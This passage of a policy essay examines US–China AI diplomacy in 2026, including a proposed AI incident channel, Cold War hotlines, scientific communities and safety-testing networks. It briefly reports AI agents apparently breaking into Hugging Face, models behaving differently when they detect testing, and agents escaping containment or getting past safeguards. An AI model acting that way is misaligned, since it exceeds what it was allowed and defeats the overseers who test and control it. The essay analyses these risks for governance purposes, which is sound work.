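| Humans must be involved in major military decisions | Bessent, on television | No |
| There will be "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations" | Trump, to reporters | No |

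The only joint text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), covers UN reform, fuel supplies, the immunity of state officials from international courts, and nuclear war, but does not mention AI. It also leaves out the 2024 promise on human control of nuclear weapons, which would have fit naturally under nuclear war, perhaps because Russia had not been part of that promise. Putin acknowledged that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

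The claim about military AI rests on Bessent's interview with CNBC on 20 November. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". A drone that picks its own target would break a rule about any decision, but perhaps not one about major actions. "Involved" is also vague, since it covers even an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation.

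China's account is compatible with Bessent's but much more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, but it mentions no military promise. The Chinese foreign ministry described no specific safety mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the military agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

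Both armed forces have reasons to prefer a loose rule. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, an article by the US government's international broadcaster VOA, quotes Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. Liao believes China's army wants AI so it can decide faster than its enemies. He fears that commanders under pressure will come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone specifies which decisions must stay with people. The Pentagon announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

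Trump told the APEC gathering that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" super intelligence. According to *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026), he later told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". These statements are consistent if he objects only to rules made by international bodies, which is how Kratsios explained American policy. But Trump added that regulation must not destroy "trillions of dollars of value" and "whoever wins SI wins". He therefore seems open to rules that cost American companies little.

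It is unclear whether the dialogue took place in November as planned. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen summit would advance it, and the presidents discussed AI there, but the published accounts of their meeting mention no separate session of AI officials. The presidents are expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The Chinese list from September includes each president's intention to attend the other's summit, but no AI agenda for Miami. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and its trade truce with China expires on 10 January 2027, so trade may well take up most of the presidents' time.

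### How would an incident channel work?

After the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and China had still agreed only in principle to explore a way of notifying each other, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Specialists interviewed by VOA explained what the two governments would have to settle.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks both countries first need rules that require large AI companies to report serious incidents. The reporting deadlines also have to be short enough. California gives developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, and 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but not all AI incidents are cybersecurity incidents.

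Even a strict deadline may not be enough, because companies can be slow to discover what their systems have done. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, the company did not conclude until 20 July that its agents had probably carried out the attack of 11 to 13 July. If the agents had attacked a Chinese company, investigators in Beijing would have had a week to blame the US government before Washington could explain what had happened.

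The governments must also agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Triolo suggests starting with AI agents that gain unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. A threshold based on access would give earlier warning, because an agent breaks in before it does damage, but it would also produce many more alerts, and officials may start to ignore them if most are harmless.

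A channel for reporting AI incidents would also need people to answer it. Triolo would give the job to technical staff at the existing safety institutes or at new regulators. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks, and wants any incident that affects nuclear command systems to reach both leaders quickly. The channel would therefore need engineers for ordinary cases and a direct route to both leaders for extreme ones. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", but a channel with permanent staff would also work under their successors.

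Finally, a warning can expose secrets. To explain how an agent escaped, a government might have to describe the model's abilities or a flaw in a company's security that others could exploit. To use invented numbers, suppose that without a warning there is a 30% chance that the damaged country mistakes an accident for an attack and retaliates, doing 100 units of harm to the country responsible, and that a warning reduces this chance to 10%. The warning then prevents 20 units of harm on average, so it is worth sending only if the embarrassment and lost secrets do less harm than that. Warnings would more likely be worth sending if countries promised to keep them confidential and used a standard form limited to what the other side needs to protect itself.

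Such a channel would be most useful for accidents. A government that had ordered an attack could lie through it, so the other side would still have to check what it was told against its own evidence.

### The hotline of 1963 and the lines nobody answered

Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone". The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 actually used teleprinters, so that leaders and translators could study a written message before replying. During the Cuban missile crisis the year before, the Americans had needed about 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev.

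The hotline proved useful in June 1967, during a war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson sent aircraft towards it and told Moscow over the hotline that they were only going to investigate. Soviet commanders could otherwise have mistaken the flight for American intervention in the war. The operators sent each other test messages every hour so that they would notice any failure before a crisis.

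Military hotlines between the United States and China have a much worse record. In April 2001, after an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, the US ambassador spent hours trying to reach Chinese officials. The two defence ministries agreed to set up a telephone link in 2008, but when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin's Chinese counterpart refused his call.

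The equipment worked, but Chinese officers generally cannot discuss a crisis until the Communist Party's leaders have decided what to say. Chinese officials have also argued that reliable crisis lines would make American forces bolder near China's coast. If they believe this, they have some reason to leave calls unanswered as a deterrent.

In September 2026, the two governments promised a military agreement on crisis communication and prevention, which they had not yet finished. An AI channel is more likely to succeed if its staff can exchange facts without political approval. Both governments could also promise to acknowledge each message within an hour, even if they need longer to reply.

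### What makes a subject negotiable?

These cases suggest that rivals agree most easily when the danger threatens both, the agreement takes away little competitive advantage, and it reveals few secrets. The 1963 hotline met all three conditions. An accidental nuclear war would have destroyed both countries, a teleprinter gave neither an advantage, and they encrypted messages with commercially available machines, so neither had to reveal its secret methods. The US–China military lines also require little disclosure, but they work badly because China has seen an advantage in staying unreachable.

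| Subject | Would both lose? | Competitive value given up | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents | Yes | Little | Some technical faults |
| Misuse by criminals or terrorists | Usually | Little, unless it restricts open models | Threat warnings, and perhaps how spies obtained them |
| Testing methods | Yes, if unsafe models spread | Some | Which dangers each side can detect |
| Pace of development | Yes, if the experts are right | A great deal | The size and progress of leading projects |

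**Accidents** are the best starting point, although a company will not enjoy hearing that its government has told Beijing about a mistake.

**Misuse by third parties** looks almost as promising. Xi told Trump in September that their countries could jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI, according to the Chinese account in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026). But Bessent claimed on CNBC that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models, which he called dangerous. The Chinese could see an American proposal on misuse as an attempt to restrict their open models. Biological weapons are probably an easier subject than hacking, because neither government could expect to benefit from a pandemic, whereas each accuses the other of hacking.

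The two governments could start by agreeing on testing procedures, such as how many attempts a tester should make before concluding that a model cannot do something. Sharing the test questions is more sensitive, because a good set of questions about making a virus could teach the recipient which steps matter. A developer who had the questions could also train a model to pass the test without making it any safer.

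An agreement on the **pace** of AI development meets only one of the conditions, that both countries stand to lose without it, and a government that doubts the danger may not accept even that. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Each therefore has something to lose from a freeze. Bessent says the United States "must stay ahead", and China rejected a slowdown in September. Greater fear of a disaster, or better verification, could make an agreement more likely.

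The same conditions explain why the two governments have put the nuclear promise of 2024 in writing but not the military promise of 2026. Giving an AI control of nuclear weapons would frighten any sensible government and offer little advantage. Letting AI direct drones or defend a ship against missiles may win battles, so a precise rule would require both armed forces to give something up.

### Are the talks worth having?

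Sceptics in each country suspect the other of using the talks for its own ends. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators claimed in July that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared losing the race, and predicted that the United States would tighten its controls anyway. The November chip rule confirmed that prediction, but it does not prove that the talks were a cover, because a government can sincerely want to prevent accidents while trying to hold back a rival.

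American sceptics worry that Beijing will use the talks as leverage, by offering to discuss safety in return for chips or threatening to walk out when it is displeased. China cancelled military talks in August 2022 after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and suspended arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to the island. The AI dialogue may be especially vulnerable to this because Bessent is also responsible for the trade negotiations and could be tempted to exchange a concession in one for a concession in the other.

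But China did not suspend the AI talks after the chip rule of 16 November, and three days later Xi was still calling for coordination on AI safety. This is mildly encouraging, though China also had a summit to host and a trade truce to protect. The incident channel would be more likely to survive such disputes if both sides agreed in advance to keep it open when other talks stop, as the United States and the Soviet Union kept their hotline open during Cold War crises.

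McGuire thinks the modest results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows, but he still values the dialogue as a way for both governments to understand the risks. Sam Bresnick of CSET, a think tank at Georgetown, also sees a conversation about risk as the most realistic goal.

The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, wants the two countries to start by agreeing on shared terms for AI risks. The confusion over the term "super intelligence" supports its case. Translation adds to the confusion because the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so an American who proposes talks on accidents may seem to be proposing talks on political stability or military power.

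Agreeing on terms can also replace agreeing on anything else. China led the five recognised nuclear powers in compiling a glossary of nuclear terms, published in 2015. Since then, China has expanded its arsenal and resisted arms control talks with Washington and Moscow. The Pentagon expects it to have about 1,000 warheads by the end of the decade, according to Ozimek (2026), in *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*.

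American and Chinese officials could instead define an incident by example, adding examples as they gain experience. They might begin with Triolo's case of an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Engineers from each side could practise on an invented incident by writing the warning they would send and checking what the other side understood. This would expose differences in vocabulary without delaying the channel until every term is defined.

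## What can scientists and research organisations do?

A channel for AI incidents needs people who can work out what a warning should contain, and governments usually leave such work to specialists. Scientists have often prepared agreements between rivals, and a few times they have changed what the rivals wanted. The best-known account of how this happens is the political scientist Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992) to a special issue of the journal *International Organization*.

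### When do governments listen to experts?

Haas describes epistemic communities as networks of recognised experts who share a diagnosis of a problem and bring it into policy. The members may come from different professions, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Unlike a lobby that wants the same policy, an epistemic community has to change its position when the evidence contradicts it.

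The process starts when ministers face a problem whose causes they don't understand and whose outcome depends on what other countries do, often after a shock has upset their usual routines. They turn to specialists, who explain the causes and which measures might help. If some of these specialists get posts in ministries and international secretariats, their view can outlast the crisis. When members of one expert community advise several governments, those governments may come to see their interests in similar ways. In the two-state example, experts could lead both governments to raise their estimates of a disaster's harm from 100 to 200 at the same time, which would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

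Experts should therefore have the most influence when governments are uncertain, the experts agree, and some of them take part in the decision. Haas notes that when experts disagree, politics tends to settle the question. He also accepts that the balance of power between states limits what advice can achieve. In a study in Haas's collection, John Ikenberry looks at the economists who helped Britain and the United States plan the postwar economy. He finds that experts could reach agreement only on matters removed from political conflict.

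Cross (2013) complains in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* that most later research looked only at groups of scientists, one case at a time. Researchers who study individual successes cannot tell how often governments ignored equally united experts.

### Pugwash and the limits on missile defence

In 1957, 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in the Canadian village of Pugwash to discuss nuclear weapons. The conferences that followed became a model for track-two dialogues, in which experts from rival countries meet unofficially to discuss matters their governments find hard to talk about.

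By the early 1960s both superpowers were developing defences against ballistic missiles, and some American scientists had concluded that these would make everyone less safe. Suppose a country believes it can deter an attack only if 200 of its warheads would get through. If its rival builds a defence that stops half of them, the country needs 400, and the rival then wants a better defence. The idea took eight years to get from a conference paper to a treaty:

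- **1964.** At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, the American physicists Jack Ruina and Murray Gell-Mann argued against missile defence. Ruina had run the Pentagon agency that did research on it. Soviet participants replied that defences save lives.
- **1964 to 1967.** The scientists kept meeting, partly in a smaller Soviet-American group that the Harvard chemist Paul Doty organised. One of its Soviet members, Mikhail Millionshchikov, was a vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences.
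- **June 1967.** Defence Secretary Robert McNamara put the same argument to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in New Jersey. Kosygin rejected it angrily.
- **1969.** Prominent American physicists campaigned against their own government's missile defence, and the Senate approved it by a single vote.
- **May 1972.** The two countries signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited each to two sites with 100 interceptors apiece.

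Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, gives an American epistemic community a key role in this change of thinking. He found that the community consisted of several factions that shared common ground against their rivals, so experts evidently don't have to agree about everything to have influence. Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999) traces the Soviet side. Few people could reach the leaders of such a centralised state, but those who did could change policy quickly. American scientists had many more ways to reach policymakers, but then had to win over Congress and the public.

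It also helped that missile defences were expensive and didn't work well, so neither country gave up much by limiting them. Soviet leaders also worried that the Americans would build the better system. The agreements of 1972 didn't limit the number of warheads a missile could carry, although many of the same scientists wanted them to. The United States was ahead in that technology and didn't want to give up its lead. The treaty on missile defences lasted 30 years, until President George W. Bush withdrew from it in 2002.

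### How ozone science became a treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but other big producers did much less. A convention signed in Vienna in March 1985 required governments to do little more than study the problem and share data. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling sharply every spring.

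In early 1987, scientists could not yet prove that CFCs were causing the Antarctic ozone hole. But they agreed on much else, because about 150 of them had worked together on an international assessment coordinated by NASA. That April, modellers from several countries met in Würzburg, West Germany, and compared what their models predicted for the same levels of CFCs. Their predictions were close enough that no government could just choose a model that suited it. In September, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

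This case fits Haas's theory well. The governments were uncertain, the experts had agreed on the main points, and people who accepted their view worked in the US Environmental Protection Agency and the UN Environment Programme. Karen Litfin's *Ozone Discourses* (1994) gives more credit to officials and campaigners who translated the science into policy than to the scientists.

Industry and political leaders also made a large difference. DuPont, which produced about a quarter of the world's CFCs, publicly backed international limits in 1986 and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Within the Reagan administration, the interior secretary preferred that people protect themselves with hats and sunglasses instead of relying on a treaty, but Reagan sided with the negotiators. Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN programme, pressed reluctant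 governments to accept real cuts. The protocol also restricted trade with countries that didn't join.

Most usefully, the Montreal Protocol required expert panels to review the science and the available substitutes at least every four years. Governments could start with a modest rule, a 50% cut in CFCs, because they had a way to tighten it. By 1988 scientists had established that CFCs were destroying ozone over Antarctica. In 1990 the parties replaced the 50% cut with a complete phase-out and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for it.

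### Whaling: good advice, too late

Expert agreement can also fail to change policy. In 1960 the International Whaling Commission asked three specialists in animal populations, from countries that weren't whaling in the Antarctic, to work out how many whales the fleets could safely kill there. In 1963 they called for a ban on hunting blue and humpback whales and much lower catches of fin whales. The commission set a quota of 10,000 "blue whale units", with one blue whale counting as two fin whales. The scientists predicted that the fleets would find only about 8,500 units, and the fleets caught 8,429.

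The forecast gave the scientists great credibility, and by 1965 the quota was down to 4,500 units. But the companies had ships to pay off and expected that any whale they spared would go to a competitor. Members could also exempt themselves from a decision by objecting to it. By the time the advice prevailed, blue whales were close to extinction. In 1982 public opinion led the commission to vote for a halt to all commercial whaling, which its scientific committee had not recommended.

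Commercial incentives in AI look more like those in whaling than those in the ozone case. A frontier developer has expensive equipment to pay off and expects a rival to take whatever it gives up. There is also no safer substitute for frontier models yet that is nearly as profitable.

### Two scientific reports on AI

The **International AI Safety Report** grew out of the Bletchley summit of 2023. Its mandate is to summarise what scientists know about the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, without recommending policies. Bengio chairs it. According to Ashton-Hart, a digital policy adviser, about 100 researchers from more than 30 countries worked on the 2025 edition. Governments nominate advisers who comment on drafts, but the writers decide the final text.

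The second edition came out in February 2026, just before the New Delhi summit. It warned that models increasingly behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. More than 30 countries and international organisations backed it, including China, Britain and the EU. The United States backed the first edition but declined to back the second, TIME reported.

The report's effect on policy is hard to trace. The first full edition appeared less than two weeks before the Paris summit, where governments set no risk thresholds. The report has been more useful as a common reference. For example, *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) quotes its finding that developers "still understand little" about how their models work to argue that rules must be able to change quickly.

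The UN's **Independent International Scientific Panel on AI** has a wider remit and a more formal position. Its 40 members serve three-year terms and are independent of any government or company, according to *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*, a Reuters report in The Standard. The General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* describes the panel's role as scientific, not regulatory.

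The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, in time for the first UN dialogue on AI governance. The report covers seven areas, from the economy to child safety, and its central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing abilities. It also describes a problem for evidence-based policy, which is that firm proof of a danger may arrive only after it is too late to prevent it. Bengio, who also co-chairs this panel, said in a statement quoted in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

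The other co-chair, the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa, said the panel had been deliberately cautious and required a broad scientific consensus for every finding. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that all 193 member states received the result. A consensus rule makes findings harder to dismiss, but it filters out the early warnings that governments most need to act in time. The panel plans shorter briefs on fast-moving subjects between its annual reports, which may help.

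So far the UN panel has mainly influenced the agenda. Global Issues reported that some of its members were expected at the Bridgetown summit in November, along with the heads of safety institutes. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said before the meeting that "action must catch up with the analysis". In Haas's terms, the scientists have reached many governments but have no established influence within the government whose companies lead in AI.

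### Talks between scientists of rival countries

The closest AI counterpart to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in 2023 and has since met in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. It brings together Western scientists such as Bengio and Stuart Russell and Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang. The participants have no official mandate and publish short joint statements. In Beijing they proposed red lines, and in Venice they called for research into verification.

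In September 2024, the first version of China's national AI safety framework listed the risk that AI could escape human control, and officials expanded on that risk in a second version a year later. The Chinese participants had been warning about this, but officials could have read the same arguments in many other places.

Other dialogues deal with more sensitive subjects. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run talks on AI and national security since 2019. In 2023 the Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, brought staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere to Geneva to meet Chinese experts. Participants in such talks had often discussed keeping AI away from nuclear weapons before Biden and Xi promised in 2024 to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions. The talks may have contributed to that promise, but there is no public record of an official changing position because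 of a meeting. Historians could reconstruct Pugwash's influence only after memoirs and archives became available.

Track-two talks work best when participants can both speak freely and reach their leaders. Chinese scientists with good access to officials may have less freedom to disagree with them, while independent Americans may have no access. Soviet participants at Pugwash were also tightly controlled, but their government ties meant they could carry the American argument to the Kremlin.

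### A network of institutes without China

Governments have also set up AI safety institutes, whatever their current official names, to test advanced AI models and study their risks. In November 2024, ten members formed an international network of these institutes: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. China is not a member. In February 2025, several Chinese research organisations, including Tsinghua University, formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the institutes.

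The network's main activity is joint testing, in which several institutes examine the same models and find out why their results differ.

| Exercise | What the institutes did | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one of Meta's open models on general knowledge, made-up answers and several languages | Small differences in method can change a score |
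| February 2025 | Members tested two open models in ten languages with over 6,000 translated prompts, on subjects such as privacy and crime | Safeguards varied between languages, and AI graders did not always agree with human ones |
| July 2025 | Members tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | How to run such tests; the institutes cared less about the models' scores |

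The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* gives the dates of the first two exercises. Britain, Singapore and Japan led the third, according to the Australian government's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) lists the EU's AI Office as one of three members that ran the tests on cyberattacks. The United States sent representatives to the network's meeting in Vancouver that month but is not on the published list of participants in the exercise.

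These exercises resemble the Würzburg meeting. If two countries test the same agent but one gives it twice as many attempts, they may disagree about whether it is dangerous only because their methods differ. The network has since completed its first document on best practice, which the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) announced after a meeting in Seoul. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) reports that the Canadian and Korean institutes signed an agreement the same month to exchange methods and tools and to support common standards. No government has yet withdrawn a model or changed a law because of a joint test.

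In December 2025 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's notice, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the change as a new focus on long-term priorities. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlights the word that was removed. The new name may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay, since the American institute had dropped "safety" from its own name that June. A network with a narrower remit can also do good technical work, but if it only measures risks, others will have to decide how much risk is too much.

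The network would be more useful if it included China, but members would then share less. Kerry and colleagues expect the deepest cooperation on AI among like-minded allies, and much narrower agreement in larger groups. They prefer many overlapping bodies to one world authority, because if one body fails, the others can carry on. This approach is sensible for research and standards, but less convincing for a limit on frontier AI, because a developer can ignore a network its government doesn't belong to.

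South Korea would like to fill part of the gap. In September 2026, the head of its institute, Myuhng-Joo Kim, discussed with a reporter the idea that a third country or an international body could examine American and Chinese AI systems if the two countries find it too difficult to examine each other's (김, 2026, *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*). Korea has the technical skill and trades heavily with both. But Chinese developers might reasonably question its neutrality, because in June it became the fourth country to form a security partnership with OpenAI (IANS, 2026, *S. Korea 4th country to forge AI security alliance with OpenAI*).

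### Which research can rivals safely share?

Safety research can make AI more capable as well as safer. The clearest example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. Paul Christiano helped invent the technique while working on safety at OpenAI, and it made ChatGPT and much of the current AI race possible.

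In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examine whether rivals could safely work together in four fields. For each field, they ask whether a joint project would advance AI capabilities worldwide, help the rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give the rival a chance to do harm.

| Field | Example | Main danger of working with a rival |
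|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | The rival hides a flaw that lets it fake compliance |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | The rival pushes for standards that favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers and software for safety research | The rival uses them to build more capable or harmful systems |
| Evaluations | Tests for help with biological weapons | The tests reveal sensitive knowledge about weapons |

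They consider verification and protocols the easier fields. Verification confirms a claim someone has already made, so it usually reveals less than an investigation. For instance, checking that a developer trained a model on a declared dataset is different from finding out what the data were. Governments can also agree in advance to limit what a check will show. Under the Open Skies Treaty, countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution.

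If partners build a verification tool together, one of them could plant a secret weakness in it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the designs and paying outsiders to find flaws. Working together on protocols is safer still, because protocols mostly contain what everyone already knows. For example, rivals could agree on how to protect model weights from theft without disclosing their own security systems.

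Sharing can be useful even when only one side does it. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. An accidental Soviet explosion would have endangered Americans too, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. A developer that found a reliable way to stop AI agents from escaping their test environment would have the same reason to give it away, provided the method didn't also make the agents better at their work.

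The paper weighs the risks of cooperation but doesn't measure the benefits, so it identifies the safest projects, which may not be the most valuable. Some of its 22 authors work for the Safe AI Forum, which organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so they have an interest in the result. Still, American and Chinese scientists are used to working together. Chinese researchers have been American researchers' most frequent foreign co-authors on AI safety since 2017, when they overtook the British.

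### Disagreement, dependence and bias

Governments may ask why they should follow experts who disagree about whether superintelligence is coming. The arms controllers Adler describes differed about many things but still agreed that missile defence would accelerate the arms race. AI experts could similarly agree that current tests are unreliable, or that agents can escape containment, without agreeing on a date for superintelligence. An honest report would describe the remaining disputes and the evidence that would settle them. It would also be more convincing if sceptics had helped to write it.

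Evaluators' dependence on the companies is a more serious difficulty. Atmospheric scientists could measure ozone without DuPont's permission, but nobody outside OpenAI can examine an unreleased OpenAI model unless the company agrees or a law compels it. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between companies and outside evaluators, and possible conflicts of interest. The companies have promised evaluators more access, but access is only a start, as the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much from test results about situations the testers didn't try.

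Governments depend on companies for the tests as well. The American institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), developed a chemistry test with Scale AI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the 600 questions concern work that could be useful or dangerous, and that models usually answered even when they recognised the danger. The results are valuable, but Meta, which builds frontier models, owns nearly half of Scale.

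Experts often move between AI companies and the government institutes that test their models. Christiano, who worked at OpenAI until 2021, still advises the American institute where he used to head safety, and he also sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee. Barring people with such careers would leave governments with less competent testers, because these people know where to look for problems. It would be better for institutes to disclose these ties, keep staff out of decisions about companies they have ties to, and get their money from taxes or a levy on all developers instead of from the company under review.

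Critics also accuse safety researchers of bias or naivety. In 1961 a US Senate subcommittee published a report that treated the Pugwash conferences as a vehicle for Soviet propaganda. In 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulation that suited it. A few wealthy donors who worry about AI catastrophe do pay for much of the research on it, and this may influence which questions researchers ask. But an answer isn't wrong just because of who funded the research. Researchers can defend themselves best by making predictions that could fail, as the whale biologists did, and by publishing the failed predictions.

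Scientists are more open to the charge of naivety when they draw political conclusions from personal trust. American and Chinese researchers may get on well while their governments still want to win. Pugwash's scientists were useful because they looked for a limit that each government could accept out of self-interest.

### From defining a problem to staffing an agreement

**Defining the problem.** A research organisation can start by recording which AI agents got past which safeguards, and how often, and by writing definitions that officials on both sides could use. Such a record shows ministers what to ask companies for, while a vague claim that AI might escape control gives them little to act on. Universities could also train testers in the many countries that cannot yet examine a frontier model.

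When a shock comes, officials use whatever proposals are ready. Researchers should **prepare options** in advance, with draft wording, costs and likely objections. The Environmental Protection Agency's estimates of skin cancer deaths gave American negotiators a strong case for cutting CFCs. Estimates of what a six-month delay would cost an AI company, and what safety researchers could do in that time, would be similarly useful.

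Scientists can make it easier for governments to restrict AI agents by developing alternatives. DuPont's substitutes, for example, made a ban on CFCs affordable. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 to develop AI that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own. If such systems could do much of the scientific work that people want from agents, governments would lose less by restricting agents. Nobody has yet shown that they can do this work, and the most profitable uses may be those in which AI acts by itself.

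**Supporting negotiations.** Scientists can test an arrangement before governments commit to it. An American and a Chinese university could repeat the network's first exercise with one open model from each country, using harmless tasks, and publish why their scores differed. Neither university would need secret information or an export licence for chips. If the method worked, the two governments could give it to their own testers.

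**Staffing a treaty.** A treaty on frontier AI would need inspectors, engineers and people who can read a training log, but few of them work for governments. Research organisations can train these people and lend them to public bodies, as long as someone else pays their salaries during the posting. They can also provide members for a standing panel, like those that inform the Montreal Protocol's four-yearly reviews. The panel would have to review any limit on computing power far more often than that, because such limits become outdated as algorithms improve.

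## What can AI companies do before governments agree?

Governments have not agreed on any limit for inspectors to check, so for now a few companies decide how fast frontier AI advances. These companies face much the same problem as states, because a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals and, in Gan's model, adds much less safety than a common rule would.

Companies can make a later agreement between governments easier. If one company slows down and stays in business, others can see that it is possible. That company also has to work out what to measure and when to stop, and officials can write the answers into law. Its decision is also a counterexample for politicians who say that nobody will ever hold back.

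Amodei calls his version of this a "race to the top". As Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few such messages. Mowshowitz likes the idea but objects that Anthropic also races to build superintelligence, which pushes its rivals to go faster.

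### From Seoul to Anthropic's retreat

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework describing when a risk would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release any model whose risks they could not keep below that point, which on paper already committed them to pause.

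*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the 12 frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best practice of all the others would have reached only 52%. Most frameworks did not specify which capabilities would lead the company to stop development, so nobody could tell when the promise in Seoul applied. The researchers graded documents, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest.

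Anthropic had made the clearest promise. Since 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. A new version, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor and Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is what models of racing firms would predict, since only a company with a clear lead has room to slow down. But the condition makes the promise weak, because a rival can release Anthropic from it by catching up, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

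### What did the pauses of 2026 cost?

Five months later, the break-in at Hugging Face led companies to pause some training, which they had stopped promising to do. Axios reported that Altman, until then a leading advocate of fast development, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

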